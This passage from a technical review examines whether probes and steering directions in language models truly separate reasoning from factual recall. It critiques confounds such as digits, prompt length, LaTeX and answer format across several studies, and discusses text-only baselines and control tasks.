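Multiple-choice questions differ from open questions in almost every way discussed so far. They are longer, they contain line breaks and option letters, and they usually end with an option or an instruction instead of a question mark. They can also change how the model arrives at the answer. When asked an open question about the capital of Australia, the model has to produce "Canberra" from memory, while in a multiple-choice version it only has to recognise the name among four. If all the factual questions offer options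 and all the arithmetic ones are open, the comparison can't separate the effects of recall from those of the multiple-choice format.

Hong and colleagues partly avoid the problem because both of their sets mix the two formats. They also divided MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, into a reasoning part and a memory part, and their direction separated those too. Option letters can't explain that result because both parts have them, but the content of the options might, since the choices are often numbers for a physics calculation and names or statements for a history question.

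LaTeX, the markup language for mathematical formulas, is common in competition problems and very rare in trivia. It lengthens "3/4" from three characters to eleven, "\frac{3}{4}", and the extra backslashes and braces mark the prompt as mathematical before the model reads any numbers. Many competition problems also end with a dollar sign, which closes the formula, followed by a full stop. A question like "What does the symbol $\pi$ stand for?" also uses LaTeX but requires only recall. If its score on the direction is close to theirs, the direction is responding at least partly to the LaTeX.

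Worked examples change several properties of a prompt at once. Sun and colleagues placed two solved additions before each sum. Such examples lengthen the prompt, add digits (including those of other answers), and show the model that a bare number should follow immediately. If only the arithmetic prompts have examples, the two sets will differ in all these ways even if the final questions are perfectly matched. Giving both sets the same number of examples solves only part of the problem, because solved additions put numbers in one set and solved trivia puts names in the other. Takagi and colleagues found that the answers to eight irrelevant examples shifted the model's estimate of a quantity, which shows that such content reaches the read-out position.

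### When the answer is the next token

With a prompt such as "327+471=", the answer starts immediately after the read-out position. As *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) explains, the model computes its scores for the next token from this position's activation at the final layer $L$. Apart from a rescaling step, the score of each candidate token $v$ is a weighted sum,

$$z_v = w_v \cdot h^{(L)}$$

where $w_v$ is a list of weights that belongs to that token. A linear probe has the same form. Suppose the model is about to write "7" after one prompt and "␣Paris" after another. Then $z_7$ is larger than $z_{\text{Paris}}$ for the sum and smaller for the question about France, so the weights $w_7 - w_{\text{Paris}}$ already form a probe that separates the two prompts perfectly. The model has, in effect, a ready-made probe for "a digit comes next", whether it calculated the digit, remembered it or guessed.

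Sun and colleagues found that the specific digit becomes readable only in late layers of Gemma 2 2B. A signal that some number will follow carries less information than the digit itself and could appear much earlier.

Factual questions with numeric answers can show whether a direction represents calculation or numeric answers. "What is 12 + 14?" and "What is the atomic number of iron?" both have the answer 26, but only the sum requires a calculation. Suppose, using invented numbers, that factual questions with names as answers average 0 along the direction, numeric facts average 8 and sums average 10. Changing the answer from a name to a number accounts for 8 of the 10 units, which leaves 2 for calculation and all other differences. If the numeric facts averaged 1 instead, answer type would account for only 1 of the 10 units.

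The reverse test uses calculations whose answers are words. "Which month comes five months after March?" and "Which month is named after the first Roman emperor?" both have the answer "August". A direction should separate this pair as well if it tracks calculation, but not if it tracks numeric answers.

### When a phrase or visible reasoning comes first

Chat models often start with "The answer is" or work through the problem step by step. The first token of the response may then be an ordinary word for both arithmetic and factual-recall prompts, rather than a digit for one and a name for the other. But the model may not have done the calculation yet when the researcher takes the measurement.

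Sun and colleagues examined this with addition word problems. They had the model write each step as an equation and took the activation at each equals sign in the response. The first digit of the step's result was again decodable, with accuracy rising sharply between layers 15 and 20 and reaching about 92 per cent in the top layers. A study that reads only the last prompt token can miss the result of a worked solution, because it becomes readable at later positions, in the response. A factual response usually has no equals sign to compare with, so moving the read-out position into the response creates a new mismatch.

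The last prompt token can still carry information about the form of the response. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (*Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, 2025) trained small neural networks on prompt activations from eight models, taken before the models had written anything. The networks could predict the response's length and number of reasoning steps, more accurately for chat models than for models without instruction training. Predictions were poor in early layers, best in the middle layers and somewhat worse near the final layers. The networks could also make these predictions, less accurately, when trained on one set of mathematics problems and tested on another.

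Expected response length is also a confound. Mathematics problems tend to produce long, step-by-step responses, while factual questions often get a single sentence. A direction that encodes expected response length would separate the two kinds of prompt in the middle layers, where the peak in separation would be easy to mistake for the start of reasoning.

Dong and colleagues interpret their result as planning. A simpler explanation is that long or difficult questions lead to long responses, so a good description of the question is enough to predict the length. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) gives the example of a task whose reasoning length is roughly proportional to the length of the input. It also finds little foresight about specific words. The correct token was among a probe's top five predictions more than half the time only for the next two tokens. The two results are compatible,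 since a model could represent the rough shape of its response without representing the specific words. Under either explanation, the activations have a property that varies with the type of prompt, so it makes little difference to an experimenter which one is right.

### When the answer is an option letter

Multiple-choice prompts can give arithmetic and factual questions the same set of answer tokens. If A, B, C and D are correct equally often in both sets, the answer letter does not indicate whether a question was arithmetic or factual. The late layers then lose the signal from answering with a digit or a name, although the options in the prompt still contain digits. Numbered options instead make the model answer every question with a digit, even one about history.

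Chat models may still explain before they choose an answer. Dong and colleagues asked for an explanation before the answer letter and found that the prompt activations predicted the letter better than chance, mainly in later layers. The last prompt token can therefore contain information about the answer even when an explanation comes first. If B is the correct answer more often in one prompt set than in the other, a probe might use that difference to tell the sets apart, even though the letter comes many words later.

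### Where each feature should show

The table lists these features with the digits and operators discussed earlier. The layers for outlying tokens, upcoming digits and response length come from the measurements above. The other layers are inferred from how each feature enters the model and need testing in any given experiment.

| Feature | Where it enters | Layers where it should show most | What would reveal it |
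|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and operators | Token embeddings, which attention copies to the last token | Early | Factual prompts that contain numbers score close to the sums |
| Length, read at the last token | Attention weights, which shrink as the prompt grows | From the first few layers | Scores change with token count within one category |
| Length, after averaging | The outlying first token, divided by the number of tokens | Middle | The separation shrinks without the outlying tokens |
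| Opening word | The first token's activation, in models without a start token | Early to middle | Scores change when only the opening word does |
| Last token | Its own embedding | Layer 0 | AUROC differs from 0.5 at layer 0 |
| Instructions and template | Attention to the surrounding text | Early to middle | A new template for both sets changes the direction |
| Options, LaTeX and worked examples | Attention to the extra tokens, and added length | Early | Factual questions in the same layout score close to the sums |
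| Type of the coming token | The model's next-token prediction | Late | Facts with numeric answers score close to the sums |
| Length of the coming response | Information about the reply at the end of the prompt | Middle | The separation shrinks when both sets call for one-word answers |

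## Studies that compare ready-made question sets

The quickest way to compare reasoning with recall is to take questions from existing benchmarks, which supply thousands with known answers. But each benchmark has its own format, question length and subject matter, so the reasoning and recall questions usually differ in several surface features.

### Six question sets and one direction

Hong and colleagues built their reasoning direction from six sets:

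| Set | Side | Questions | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Reasoning | School-level word problems in English | Open |
| MGSM | Reasoning | GSM8K problems in ten other languages | Open |
| MMLU-Pro-R | Reasoning | College-level questions that GPT-4o scored above 0.5 | Ten options |
| PopQA | Memory | Facts about people, places and other entities | Open |
| C-Eval-H | Memory | Humanities exam questions in Chinese | Multiple choice |
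| MMLU-Pro-M | Memory | College-level questions that GPT-4o scored at 0.5 or below | Ten options |

They studied the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B and OLMo 2 7B. At every layer, they computed the mean-difference direction from the last-token activations. When they plotted the base models' middle-layer activations along the two axes of greatest variation, a straight line separated the reasoning questions from the memory questions. In all eight models, the activations for most reasoning questions pointed along the direction, and those for most memory questions pointed against it.

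In three of the four families, the base and instruction-tuned versions had very similar profiles across the layers. Hong and colleagues suggest that the feature forms during pretraining. That may be true, but base models also represent digits and length, so a surface feature would produce the same pattern.

### How GPT-4o scored the questions

Four of the six benchmarks went whole to one side. MMLU-Pro covers 14 fields, from mathematics to law, so Hong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to place each of its questions on a scale from 0 (recall) to 1 (reasoning). Their instructions included these guidelines:

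- add 0.5 if the question contains numerical values or percentages
- add 0.3 for each calculation step
- add 0.2 for unit conversions
- subtract 0.4 if the answer appears word for word in science textbooks

Digits are therefore part of the definition of reasoning. On these points alone, a question with numbers needs one calculation step to pass the threshold of 0.5, while a question without numbers needs two. The instructions also score inference from humanities knowledge at 0, the same as pure recall. One of their worked examples, a legal question about liability for an injury, gets 0.35 even though it takes several steps of reasoning according to the accompanying analysis.

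GPT-4o's scores include 0.35 and 0.85, which no combination of these point amounts can produce, so it did not simply add up the points. Still, the guidelines tend to put questions with numbers in one half of MMLU-Pro and questions with legal or historical arguments in the other. The two halves share a format but differ in subject and in their use of digits, more or less by design.

Three of the authors also scored 100 of the questions themselves. They agreed closely on which side of the threshold a question belonged (a kappa of 0.88, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and their average score had a rank correlation of 0.851 with GPT-4o's. But they followed the same instructions as GPT-4o, including the half point for numbers, so their agreement shows that people can apply the guidelines consistently, not that the guidelines measure reasoning.

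The scores also correlated with the questions' positions along the direction, with rank correlations of 0.840 in the base version of Llama 3 8B and 0.752 in the base version of Mistral 7B. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that questions lie on a spectrum, with those that need both memory and reasoning in the middle.

Correlations of this size don't require a spectrum. Suppose a direction sorts the questions perfectly into two equal halves, but orders the questions within each half at random. If ranks run from 0 to 1, the average rank is 1/4 in the lower half and 3/4 in the upper half, on both measures. Each half then lies 1/4 from the overall average, so the covariance is 1/16. The variance of evenly spread ranks is 1/12, which gives

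$$\rho = \frac{1/16}{1/12} = 0.75$$

Mistral's 0.752 is almost exactly this value, and Llama's is somewhat higher. In practice some questions fell on the wrong side, so the direction probably carries finer information than a two-way split. But the score rises when a question has more numbers and calculation steps, so the finer information could be about how mathematical the question looks.

Hong and colleagues also tested two sets of programming tasks, which fell near the boundary. They argue that this is expected because programming takes both memory and reasoning. The result would be equally expected if programming prompts look less mathematical than word problems and more mathematical than trivia questions.

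### Does the direction follow surface patterns?

The best argument against a surface explanation is still that a single direction separates the sets across formats, subjects and languages. Chinese humanities questions, for example, fall on the same side as English trivia, and physics and history questions group together when both need a lot of reasoning.

Numbers are harder to rule out as a confound than language or layout. GSM8K and MGSM are word problems about quantities, and the reasoning half of MMLU-Pro was selected with a scoring guide that favours numbers. PopQA questions are about relations between entities and rarely need a number. So the reasoning questions tend to contain more numbers than the memory questions, whatever the format, subject or language. Length is a less likely confound, because a legal scenario in the memory half of MMLU-Pro can be as long as a word problem.

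According to the paper's description of the method, the averages include all six sets. The plots therefore show that one direction fits the sets used to compute it, which is easier than transferring to new sets. A stricter test would compute the direction from the two halves of MMLU-Pro alone and then apply it to GSM8K and PopQA.

The appendices contain the scoring instructions, the human check, further plots by layer and subject, and the intervention settings. They include no text-only baseline for length or vocabulary, so readers cannot tell how much of the separation the wording alone would have produced. Nabi's later re-examination addresses this gap.

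The paper includes two memory questions that Llama 3 8B represented on the reasoning side. One asks for the speed of data transmission in a "4-G network". The other gives the speed of a sound wave of frequency f as v and asks for the speed of a wave of frequency 4f, which is also v because the speed of sound doesn't depend on frequency. Neither question needs a calculation, but both contain a digit and ask about a physical quantity. Two hand-picked examples are weak evidence, but they are the kind of error we would expect if the direction followed mathematical-looking text.

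### What the steering results can show

Hong and colleagues also tested whether the direction affects the answers. They added a multiple of it to the activation of every token in the question, at one layer:

$$h'^{(l)}(x) = h^{(l)}(x) + \alpha\, r^{(l)}$$

Here $r^{(l)}$ is the mean-difference direction and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention, which is called steering. They used a positive $\alpha$ for the reasoning sets and a negative one for the memory sets. They tried strengths in steps of 0.05 on validation questions and applied the best one to the test questions. The table gives the base models' accuracy before and after steering, in per cent.

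| Set | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro-M | 41.1 → 48.3 | 37.5 → 50.1 | 37.8 → 43.6 | 19.4 → 25.0 |
| PopQA | 33.4 → 35.6 | 29.2 → 30.3 | 30.1 → 30.9 | 19.2 → 20.1 |
| C-Eval-H | 45.2 → 47.4 | 52.1 → 52.1 | 38.2 → 44.0 | 26.0 → 28.9 |
| MMLU-Pro-R | 24.2 → 33.5 | 29.2 → 44.7 | 20.8 → 21.7 | 11.3 → 16.5 |
| GSM8K | 49.0 → 53.1 | 61.9 → 63.5 | 35.1 → 36.2 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
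| MGSM | 28.5 → 34.6 | 45.8 → 47.0 | 12.0 → 12.0 | 10.1 → 11.3 |

Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 cases and never fell. The average gain was 7.8 points on the two halves of MMLU-Pro and 2.0 points on the other four sets.

The lack of any losses is less impressive than it looks, because a setting that hurt accuracy would rarely have been selected. The experimenters used each set's known category to choose the sign, then picked the strength that worked best on validation questions. Separate test questions guard against a strength that did best in validation by chance. They don't show that this particular direction matters, because some other vector might also have helped at its best strength. Testing that would require tuning a random vector of the same length in the same way.

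The large gains on MMLU-Pro may also come from shorter answers. The models could write at most 200 tokens, and a base model that hasn't given an option letter by then gets no credit. If steering shortened the answers, accuracy would rise without any improvement in reasoning or recall. Counting the unfinished answers before and after steering would show whether this happened.

A second experiment is more informative because it applied a range of positive and negative strengths to the same sets. All four models became more accurate on GSM8K as $\alpha$ rose above zero, and more accurate on the memory half of MMLU-Pro as $\alpha$ fell. A vector that helped or harmed the model in general wouldn't have opposite effects on the two sets, so the direction's effect on behaviour depends on the kind of question. Processing type could explain this, but steering could also make the model treat any prompt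 as a mathematics problem and respond with equations and numbers, which would help with word problems and hurt with history questions.

The experiment also included GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with new numbers and other details. Negative steering lowered accuracy more on GSM-Symbolic than on GSM8K, and a slightly negative $\alpha$ even raised GSM8K accuracy a little. Hong and colleagues suspect that GSM8K was in the models' training data and that the models had partly memorized the answers. The difference between the two sets is their best evidence that the direction is related to processing type, since the problems look almost identical. A random vector would be a useful control here too, because any disturbance might lower accuracy more on problems the model has learned less well.

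Finally, they selected 184 MMLU-Pro questions that lay on the wrong side for their score and that Llama 3 8B had answered incorrectly. Steering them towards the other side raised accuracy from 0 to 21 per cent. But accuracy could not have fallen below 0, and a random guess among ten options is right 10 per cent of the time, so even an intervention that only scrambled the answers would have corrected some.

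### Equations, prose and word problems

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2025), in *On Representational Dissociation of Language and Arithmetic in Large Language Models*, used simpler prompts and more controls. Brain imaging suggests that people process language and non-linguistic reasoning in different regions, and they wanted to know whether language models keep language and arithmetic apart in a similar way. They read the last-token activations of three instruction-tuned models on six kinds of prompt:

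| Prompts | Example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text in five languages | How do you view the nature of the world we live in? | Training, as language |
| Facts with numeric answers | What is the atomic number of hydrogen? | Training, as language |
| Equations | 3*1-2=? | Training, as arithmetic |
| Spelled-out equations | three times one minus two equals? | Training, as arithmetic |
| Facts with a calculation added | {the number of fingers displayed in a peace sign}-1=? | Test only |
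| GSM8K word problems | A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber ... | Test only |

In Gemma 2 9B, a linear probe separated held-out language and arithmetic prompts with 100 per cent accuracy at every layer after the embeddings. A second test, which compared distances within and between clusters, also showed separation for most pairs of clusters and layers. Spelled-out equations were about as far from plain text as equations in digits were.

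The factual questions also have numeric answers, so the type of answer can't explain why the probe tells them apart from equations. The spelled-out equations contain no digits, so digit characters can't be the whole explanation. But the probe could still be detecting numbers in the prompt. The example factual question has no numbers in its wording, while the example spelled-out equation consists entirely of number words and operators, and models represent number words partly the same way as digits.

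The failure at the embedding layer shows only that the last token, usually a question mark, isn't responsible for the separation. Kisako and colleagues argue that it also shows the separation isn't just a difference in tokens. But one attention module can bring in the earlier tokens, so a difference in tokens alone would produce perfect separation from the first layer onwards.

The probe was equally accurate at distinguishing equations written in digits from the same equations written in words. Both versions require the same calculation, so a perfect score is not evidence that the model calculates the answers differently.

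The prompts also differed unintentionally in that every set except the plain text began with an instruction to answer only in numbers. The plain texts made up 500 of the 700 language prompts, so the probe could have identified most of the language class by the missing instruction. This difference can't explain how the probe separated equations from factual questions, because both began with the instruction.

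The most informative result is that the probe classified prompts mixing language with arithmetic as language at every layer. These prompts were word problems and factual questions with a calculation added. For example, asking for the number of fingers in a peace sign requires recall, and asking for that number minus one adds a calculation but keeps most of the wording. A probe that detected calculation should have classified such prompts as arithmetic.

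Surface form explains this well if the relevant feature is the share of numbers and operators in the prompt, rather than the presence of a digit or equals sign, since the peace-sign example has both. All six words of the spelled-out example belong to the sum. The peace-sign example has nine ordinary words before the subtraction, and the robe problem has one digit among 21 words. The score at the last token in the simple attention head described earlier depends on this kind of share.

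Kisako and colleagues also shuffled the words of the plain texts. The shuffled texts stayed close to the originals and far from the equations. Shuffling destroys most of the grammar and much of the meaning but keeps the vocabulary and length, so the distance from the equations evidently doesn't depend on whether the sentences are readable.

Kisako and colleagues suggest another explanation, that models have many arithmetic regions, one for each task format, instead of a universal one. The model may also not have finished the calculation by the last prompt token, or may have got it wrong. It correctly answered only about 55 per cent of the facts with a calculation, and the instruction to give only numbers discouraged the written working that word problems often need.

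The probe is another possible reason. A linear probe has to assign every prompt to one of two classes, even a prompt unlike its training examples, and both mixed sets formed their own clusters. The label "language" may mean little more here than "not a bare equation". The activations could still represent the calculation along a direction that the probe doesn't use.

The probe detects calculation poorly, but this doesn't show that models calculate differently in prose. Kisako and colleagues acknowledge that causal tests are needed to link these clusters to what the models can do.

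### Linguistic puzzles and factual queries

Fartale and colleagues compared 30 recall prompts with 30 reasoning prompts in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Besides the questions about capitals and continents, they used puzzles in the style of the International Linguistics Olympiad. Each puzzle lists sentences in a language like Chickasaw with their English translations and asks for translations of new sentences. The puzzles have many lines and mostly unfamiliar words, while a factual query is usually one line of plain English.

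One of their measures, attention entropy, depends directly on prompt length. They describe recall as having lower attention entropy in the early layers, which means that heads spread their attention less widely. A head that attends equally to $T$ tokens has an entropy of $\ln T$, or about 2.3 for a 10-token question and 5.0 for a 150-token puzzle. Short prompts would therefore tend to have lower entropy even if the model processed both kinds of prompt identically.

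Their account of the layers isn't consistent either. They conclude that the early layers support recall and the deeper ones reasoning, but in cross-validation the only layers that consistently favoured reasoning were 1, 2 and 18. Fifteen others, ranging from layer 3 to layer 25, favoured recall.

The interventions are stronger evidence. Disabling the recall components lowered recall by 15 per cent and reasoning by 2. Disabling the reasoning components lowered reasoning by 14 per cent and recall by 3, while disabling random components of the same size changed either result by only 2 per cent. With 30 prompts of each kind, however, a 15 per cent drop is only four or five questions. The "reasoning" components might also be the ones that handle long prompts or foreign words.

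### A fixed direction in reinforcement learning

Xia and colleagues added the MATH training problems to the datasets of Hong and colleagues and used the resulting direction to reward responses during training. They had GPT-4o divide the 7,500 MATH problems with a revised guide, under which problems scored low if they required applying a known formula and high if they required several steps of deduction. This is an improvement because both halves consist of mathematics. But the MATH problems are only one of four sources on each side, and the original differences between the sides remain in the other three.

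The read-out position was the last prompt token at the final layer, so the direction may partly encode how the response will begin.

Xia and colleagues computed the direction once and kept it fixed. By the end of training, a freshly computed direction had turned by only 5.75 degrees in the 1.7-billion-parameter model and 4.86 degrees in the 4-billion one. In the smaller model, the original direction still classified about 92 per cent of the examples correctly. This stability justifies computing the direction only once, but it doesn't help identify what the direction represents, because the training method penalises drift from the original model, and a direction for digits or length would probably have been just as stable.

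The method also depends on where it draws the line between reasoning and memorisation. It counts a response as reasoning if the projection of its average activation onto the direction is above zero. If $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average activations of the two original prompt sets, the point halfway between them projects to

$$(\mu_+ - \mu_-)\cdot\frac{\mu_+ + \mu_-}{2} = \frac{|\mu_+|^2 - |\mu_-|^2}{2}$$

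which is zero only if both averages have the same length. The threshold may therefore be off-centre even for the original prompts. It is harder still to interpret for responses, since the direction comes from the last prompt token and the method applies it to an average over the whole response.

On AIME25, a set of hard competition problems, only 40 per cent of the smaller model's responses counted as reasoning after training with DiRL, and 60 per cent of the larger model's. With the strongest rival method, the figures were 35.8 and 45.8 per cent. Xia and colleagues present the increase as evidence that DiRL encourages reasoning, but DiRL rewards models for giving responses that count as reasoning, so we would expect an increase.

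The smaller model also answered 77 per cent of GSM-Symbolic problems correctly, compared with 67 per cent for two rival methods. This suggests it learned to handle new numbers better, whatever the direction represents. Xia and colleagues removed four parts of their method in turn, and performance fell each time, but they did not replace the direction with a random one or one computed from surface features. For example, training with a direction that separates long trivia questions from short ones would show how much of the gain is related to reasoning.

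## How much can be predicted from the text alone

Hong and colleagues' study lacks text-only baselines, which are classifiers that predict a prompt's category from its text without using activations. If such a classifier does about as well as a probe, the probe's score is weak evidence that the activations represent anything beyond wording. Nabi built one baseline from prompt length and another from word counts, and compared both with probes on Qwen3-0.6B.

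### Building the baselines

For a length classifier, the researcher runs every prompt through the model's tokenizer, counts the tokens and fits a logistic regression, which turns the count $T$ into a probability:

$$P(\text{arithmetic} \mid T) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(wT + b)}}$$

An optimiser picks $w$ and $b$ to fit the training prompts. The classifier labels a new prompt as arithmetic if the probability is above 0.5, which amounts to choosing a cut-off length. Computing AUROC doesn't require the fit, since the researcher can rank the prompts by length.

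A single cut-off can miss a large difference in length. Suppose half of the arithmetic prompts are bare sums with 7 tokens, the other half are word problems with 80, and every factual question has between 12 and 20. Length is then enough to identify every prompt's category, but ranking by length yields an AUROC of 0.5, because half of the arithmetic prompts rank below the factual ones and half above. A classifier with a separate weight for each range of lengths can tell the two categories apart.

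The word-count classifier uses TF-IDF, short for term frequency–inverse document frequency. The researcher lists every word in the training prompts and turns each prompt into a list of numbers, one for each word $w$ in that vocabulary:

$$v_w(x) = n_w(x)\,\ln\frac{N}{N_w}$$

Here $n_w(x)$ is the number of times the word occurs in prompt $x$, $N$ is the number of training prompts, and $N_w$ is the number of training prompts that contain the word. The logarithm reduces the influence of words that occur in nearly every prompt. With 320 training prompts, it is 0.29 for a word found in 240 of them and 4.38 for a word found in 4. Software packages use slightly different versions of the formula. A logistic regression then learns one weight per word, perhaps positive for "remainder" and negative for "actor". *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes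 this as the same kind of classifier as a linear probe, with word counts in place of activations.

### Three attempts to match length

Nabi began with 500 competition problems from MATH-500 and factual questions from PopQA. Token count alone separated the two sets with an accuracy of 0.965 and an AUROC of 0.994. A probe could hardly do better, so there was little reason at that point to look for reasoning in the activations.

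Next, Nabi paired mathematics problems with factual questions of almost the same length. Nearly all PopQA questions are very short and most MATH-500 problems are longer, so only 20 prompts remained. That is too few to test a linear probe with 1,024 weights, which can separate 20 points under practically any labelling. A single error on held-out prompts would also change the accuracy by five percentage points.

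For the main experiment, Nabi added GSM8K word problems and TriviaQA trivia questions. The four datasets contained 160,624 questions, or 97,477 without duplicates. Nabi sorted these by length into bins ten tokens wide and matched mathematics problems with factual questions within each bin, which gave 200 of each. All 400 used the same prompt template, and Nabi read the activation at the last prompt token in each of the 28 layers. Nabi evaluated every classifier with five-fold cross-validation.

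| Classifier | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Length, MATH-500 against PopQA | 0.965 | 0.994 |
| Length, 400 matched prompts | 0.6475 | 0.6645 |
| TF-IDF, 400 matched prompts | 0.9600 | 0.9911 |
| Mean-difference direction, layer 18 | 0.9975 | 1.0000 |
| Linear probe, layer 12 | 0.9975 | 1.0000 |
| Linear probe, shuffled labels | 0.4875 | 0.4816 |

Binning weakened the length confound a great deal without removing it. Two prompts in the same bin can still differ by nine tokens, and the remaining AUROC suggests that such differences were fairly systematic. If every bin held equal numbers of both kinds, pairs of prompts from different bins would contribute 0.5 on average, and only pairs from the same bin could raise the AUROC. With the prompts spread evenly over $k$ bins, it could be at most

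$$0.5 + \frac{0.5}{k}$$

A value of 0.6645 requires $k$ to be about three or less. So either most of the 400 prompts were in a few narrow bins, with one kind of prompt usually longer than the other inside each bin, or the bins weren't evenly matched. Either would matter, because small differences in length affect attention most in short prompts.

Matching also changes which prompts remain in the comparison. Mathematics problems are usually longer than trivia questions, so matching them by length keeps unusual examples of both. The paper gives the final number of prompts but no count for each dataset, so readers can't tell whether the mathematics half is mainly word problems or short competition problems full of LaTeX. Directions computed from these two mixtures could differ considerably.

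### Sixteen errors against one

TF-IDF got 16 of the 400 prompts wrong, and the best activation-based classifiers got one wrong. If both methods were equally accurate, a result this lopsided would occur by chance less than once in 3,000 tries.

The activation scores come from the best of 28 layers, which inflates them. *Why2Speak* (2026) explains that choosing the layer on the same data used for evaluation makes probes look too good, and it selects layers within the training data. Nabi doesn't describe such a step. The inflation is probably small here, since the full probe was nearly perfect at every layer, but when one method makes a single error, two or three more errors would noticeably change the comparison.

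Nabi concludes that the activations carry "strictly more separating information than surface lexical statistics alone". This is fair if it refers only to the word counts in the baseline, but it would be wrong as a claim about the text. The model computes its activations from the prompt, so they can't contain information about the category that the prompt lacks, and a good enough classifier would do just as well from the text. The 15 extra prompts show that the model extracts more from the text than TF-IDF does, but much of what TF-IDF misses is still surface form.

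TF-IDF treats different numbers, such as "327" and "471", as unrelated words, so a weight learned for one doesn't apply to the other. By default, the Python library scikit-learn also drops punctuation and single characters, which would turn "7 + 5 =" into an empty list. Nabi doesn't give the settings of the TF-IDF classifier. If it used this default, it couldn't use operators, single-digit numbers or LaTeX backslashes, all of which the language model receives as tokens.

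*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses a baseline that counts words and word pairs but ignores any found in only one prompt, so most specific numbers would drop out. Another of its baselines uses hand-picked features, including the number of digits, commas and capitalised words, the length of the question, whether it mentions a year, and whether it ends in a question mark. Counts of digits and capitalised words alone might separate sums from questions about famous people almost perfectly. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, which studies unsafe prompts, compared single words, word pairs, text length and sequences of three to five characters. The character sequences did best, so testing only single words would have underestimated how much can be predicted from the text.

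TF-IDF also lacks the information about words that a model learns in pretraining. If "trapezoid" doesn't occur in the 320 training prompts, the classifier has no weight for it, while the pretrained model already represents it much like "parallelogram". More training prompts can reduce this disadvantage. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A similar improvement in Nabi's experiment would close most of the remaining gap.

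In the same paper, activations add information about sentiment that word counts can't easily supply. TF-IDF reached 0.83 at classifying text as positive or negative, and an activation-based method reached 0.97, since phrases like "not bad" depend on how words combine. The gap between Nabi's probe and the text baseline is under 0.01 AUROC. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports gaps of 0.01 to 0.03 in a Gemma model and concludes that its own probe may rely partly on surface features. By that standard, Nabi's probe is at least as suspect, although a baseline of 0.99 leaves almost no room for a larger gap.

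The most useful evidence would be the 16 prompts that TF-IDF got wrong, which Nabi doesn't list. If they were mathematics problems with unusual vocabulary, the model's wider knowledge of words would explain the difference. If they included factual questions about quantities that the activations correctly placed with the other facts, a vocabulary explanation would be harder to defend.

A model might represent the kind of processing a question needs even if the question's vocabulary also predicts it, so a strong baseline doesn't prove that the probe relies on wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* defines what a probe adds as its best accuracy minus that of the strongest baseline. For Nabi, the difference is 3.75 percentage points. One of the paper's baselines also includes the question's subject area. In Nabi's data, the source dataset determines the label,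 so a baseline given the dataset would score 100 per cent, and even a better probe couldn't add anything unless the prompts were changed.

### Several confounds in one direction

We saw earlier that perfect scores can't support Nabi's case against separate directions for length, topic and format. Imperfect scores couldn't support it either.

Suppose the two groups differ in ten unrelated surface features, each with its own direction at right angles to the others. Along each direction, the group averages lie 1.5 standard deviations apart, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. The mean-difference direction combines all ten features, so the averages along it lie $1.5 \times \sqrt{10} \approx 4.7$ standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 0.9996. If the variation within the groups is normal, independent and equally large in every direction, no linear probe can do better, so this single direction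 matches the full probe even though there are ten confounds.

Nabi also points out that two methods found similar directions. The mean difference and the probe's weights had an average cosine similarity of 0.85, with a maximum of 0.99 in the first layer and a minimum of about 0.73 near layer 15. Nabi regards this as stronger evidence for a simple structure than either method's accuracy. But in the example with ten features, the two directions would be identical, so their similarity doesn't show how many differences each direction combines.

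Comparing scores within one group would be more informative. If factual questions with digits, or longer factual questions, score closer to the mathematics problems than other factual questions do, then those features contribute to the direction. Nabi's existing data would be enough to check this.

### How much the later layers add

In the earliest layers, the mean-difference direction has an AUROC of about 0.992, almost the same as the 0.9911 for TF-IDF on the text. This fits Nabi's suggestion that the early layers retain surface information that correlates with the labels.

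AUROC rose by only 0.008 between the first layers and layer 18. The later layers may still contribute something, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the groups can move much further apart without changing it. At layer 18, the average scores were about −19.7 for facts and +19.7 for mathematics, and the two ranges barely overlapped. But because AUROC is almost at its maximum in the first layers, it can't show where in the network a calculation takes place, if one takes place at all.

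### Shuffled labels and control tasks

When Nabi shuffled the labels before training the probe, accuracy fell to 0.4875. This control checks the procedure but can't reveal a confound, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with digits, length and vocabulary as well as their link with calculation. A TF-IDF classifier trained on shuffled labels would also fall to chance.

*From Encoding to Generation* (2026) shows how misleading the control can be as a reference point. Its probes had to identify which of ten emotions a description expressed:

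| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance | 10.0 |
| Shuffled labels | 10.6 |
| Probe on the token embeddings | 54.5 |
| TF-IDF | 54.6 |
| Probe on layer 11 | 63.6 |

Next to the shuffled labels, layer 11 appears to add 53 percentage points. Next to the words in the text, it adds nine.

Nabi presents the shuffled labels as an answer to a concern raised by Hewitt and Liang (2019) in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, but their test works differently. They studied probes that assign each word in a sentence one of 45 part-of-speech labels. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it in both training and test sentences, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. Because the labels are random but fixed for each word, a probe can succeed only by memorising them.

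Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. On ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of 4.5. The network's high accuracy on the real task is less informative about ELMo because the network could learn the control task's arbitrary labels almost as well.

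Nabi's shuffled labels don't measure this. A random label for one prompt doesn't help predict the label of a different prompt in the test set, so accuracy should fall to chance however much the probe can memorise. A closer equivalent would, for instance, assign a random label to each opening word and use the same label in training and test prompts.

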